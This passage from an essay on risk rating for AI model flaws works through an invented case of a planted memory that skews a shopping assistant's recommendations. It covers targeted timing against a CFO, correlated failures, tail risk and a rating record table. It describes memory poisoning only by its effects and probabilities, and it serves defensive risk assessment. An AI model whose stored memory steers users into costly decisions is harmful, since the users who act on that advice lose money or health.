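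Averages are also misleading when attackers choose the moment. An attacker who learns that a CFO is about to pick a cloud provider can plant the memory that week and word it for that decision. Suppose the attack has a 20 percent chance of taking hold, a 25 percent chance of then changing the recommendation, and a 50 percent chance that the CFO follows the changed recommendation and loses $2 million. The expected loss from this one victim is $50,000, almost as much as from all 100,000 people in the mass campaign. The rater should therefore calculate the expected loss from a targeted attack separately. A rater who has no basis for estimating how likely anyone is to attempt the attack should label the result as the expected loss if someone does.

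Failures can also be correlated, because copies of a model share its weaknesses. If the 120 expected harms were independent, the actual number would usually be between about 100 and 140. But suppose the flaw causes harm only if a certain news event prompts everyone to ask about the same subject. If that event has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cause 1,200 harms, the expected number is still 120, but the most likely number is zero and the other possibility is ten times the average. Many simultaneous losses can also do more damage than the same losses spread over a year, for example if thousands of users sell the same investment on the same day. The formula's total should come with an estimate of the harm on a day when many copies fail together.

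Even without correlation, an expected loss can obscure the risk of a catastrophe. The mass campaign has an expected loss of $60,000, and so does a flaw with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a single $600 million loss. Most companies could absorb the campaign's losses, but a $600 million loss might bankrupt them. *MIL-STD-1629A* solves this problem by keeping a separate expected number for each severity category.

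For the worst category, the probability of even one occurrence matters more than the expected number. Jones and colleagues calculate this probability by multiplying the chances that each query goes well and subtracting the result from 1. If each of the example's 600,000 decisions had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 45 percent. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 million runs without a disaster to show that the rate was no higher than one in a million. Where such testing is impossible, it is safer to follow the ISO guidance and judge by severity alone.

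### What a rating should record

A single score can't hold all this information. The record below is also an original synthesis. Its separate treatment of severity and probability comes from ISO 14971, and its detection entry comes from FMEA. It includes version-specific results because the poisoning experiments showed the need for them. The right-hand column continues the invented example.

| Entry | Planted memory |
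|---|---|
| What the rater assessed | One version of the assistant and its memory software, over 60 days of ordinary shopping questions |
| Expected number of harms | 120 with middle values; 90 percent range of 18 to 790 |
| Typical loss | $500 |
| Worst credible outcome | A company signs a multimillion-dollar contract because of the advice |
| Detectability | Users are unlikely to notice; the vendor can search stored memories for the planted text |
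| Reversibility | The vendor can delete the memory and any copies; users may not recover their money |
| Weakest evidence | The chance that a changed decision does harm |

A rater should support the worst credible outcome with a plausible chain of events and write down each step, so that someone who disagrees can point to the step they doubt. A rater who can't estimate the chain's probability should say so and still include the outcome.

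Reversibility needs separate answers for the flaw and the harm, because repairing the assistant doesn't undo the harm. A person who stopped taking medication on an assistant's advice may be permanently injured.

An organization that needs a severity band can assign one from the typical loss and the worst credible outcome, then use the expected number of harms to set the repair priority. It must choose the thresholds itself, since no calculation can determine how many $500 losses are as bad as one serious injury. It should set them before a case arises, as a laboratory should with its risk tiers.

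The record should also list the events that require a new rating:

- The developer updates the model or retrains it on a different mixture of data, which can strengthen an effect that earlier tests missed.
- The memory software changes how it stores or retrieves information.
- The assistant gains the power to act, for example by making purchases it could previously only recommend.
- A new group of users adopts it for more consequential decisions.
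- Someone starts using the flaw in real attacks or finds a way to make it work more often.
- The vendor's fix turns out to have left copies of the planted memory behind.
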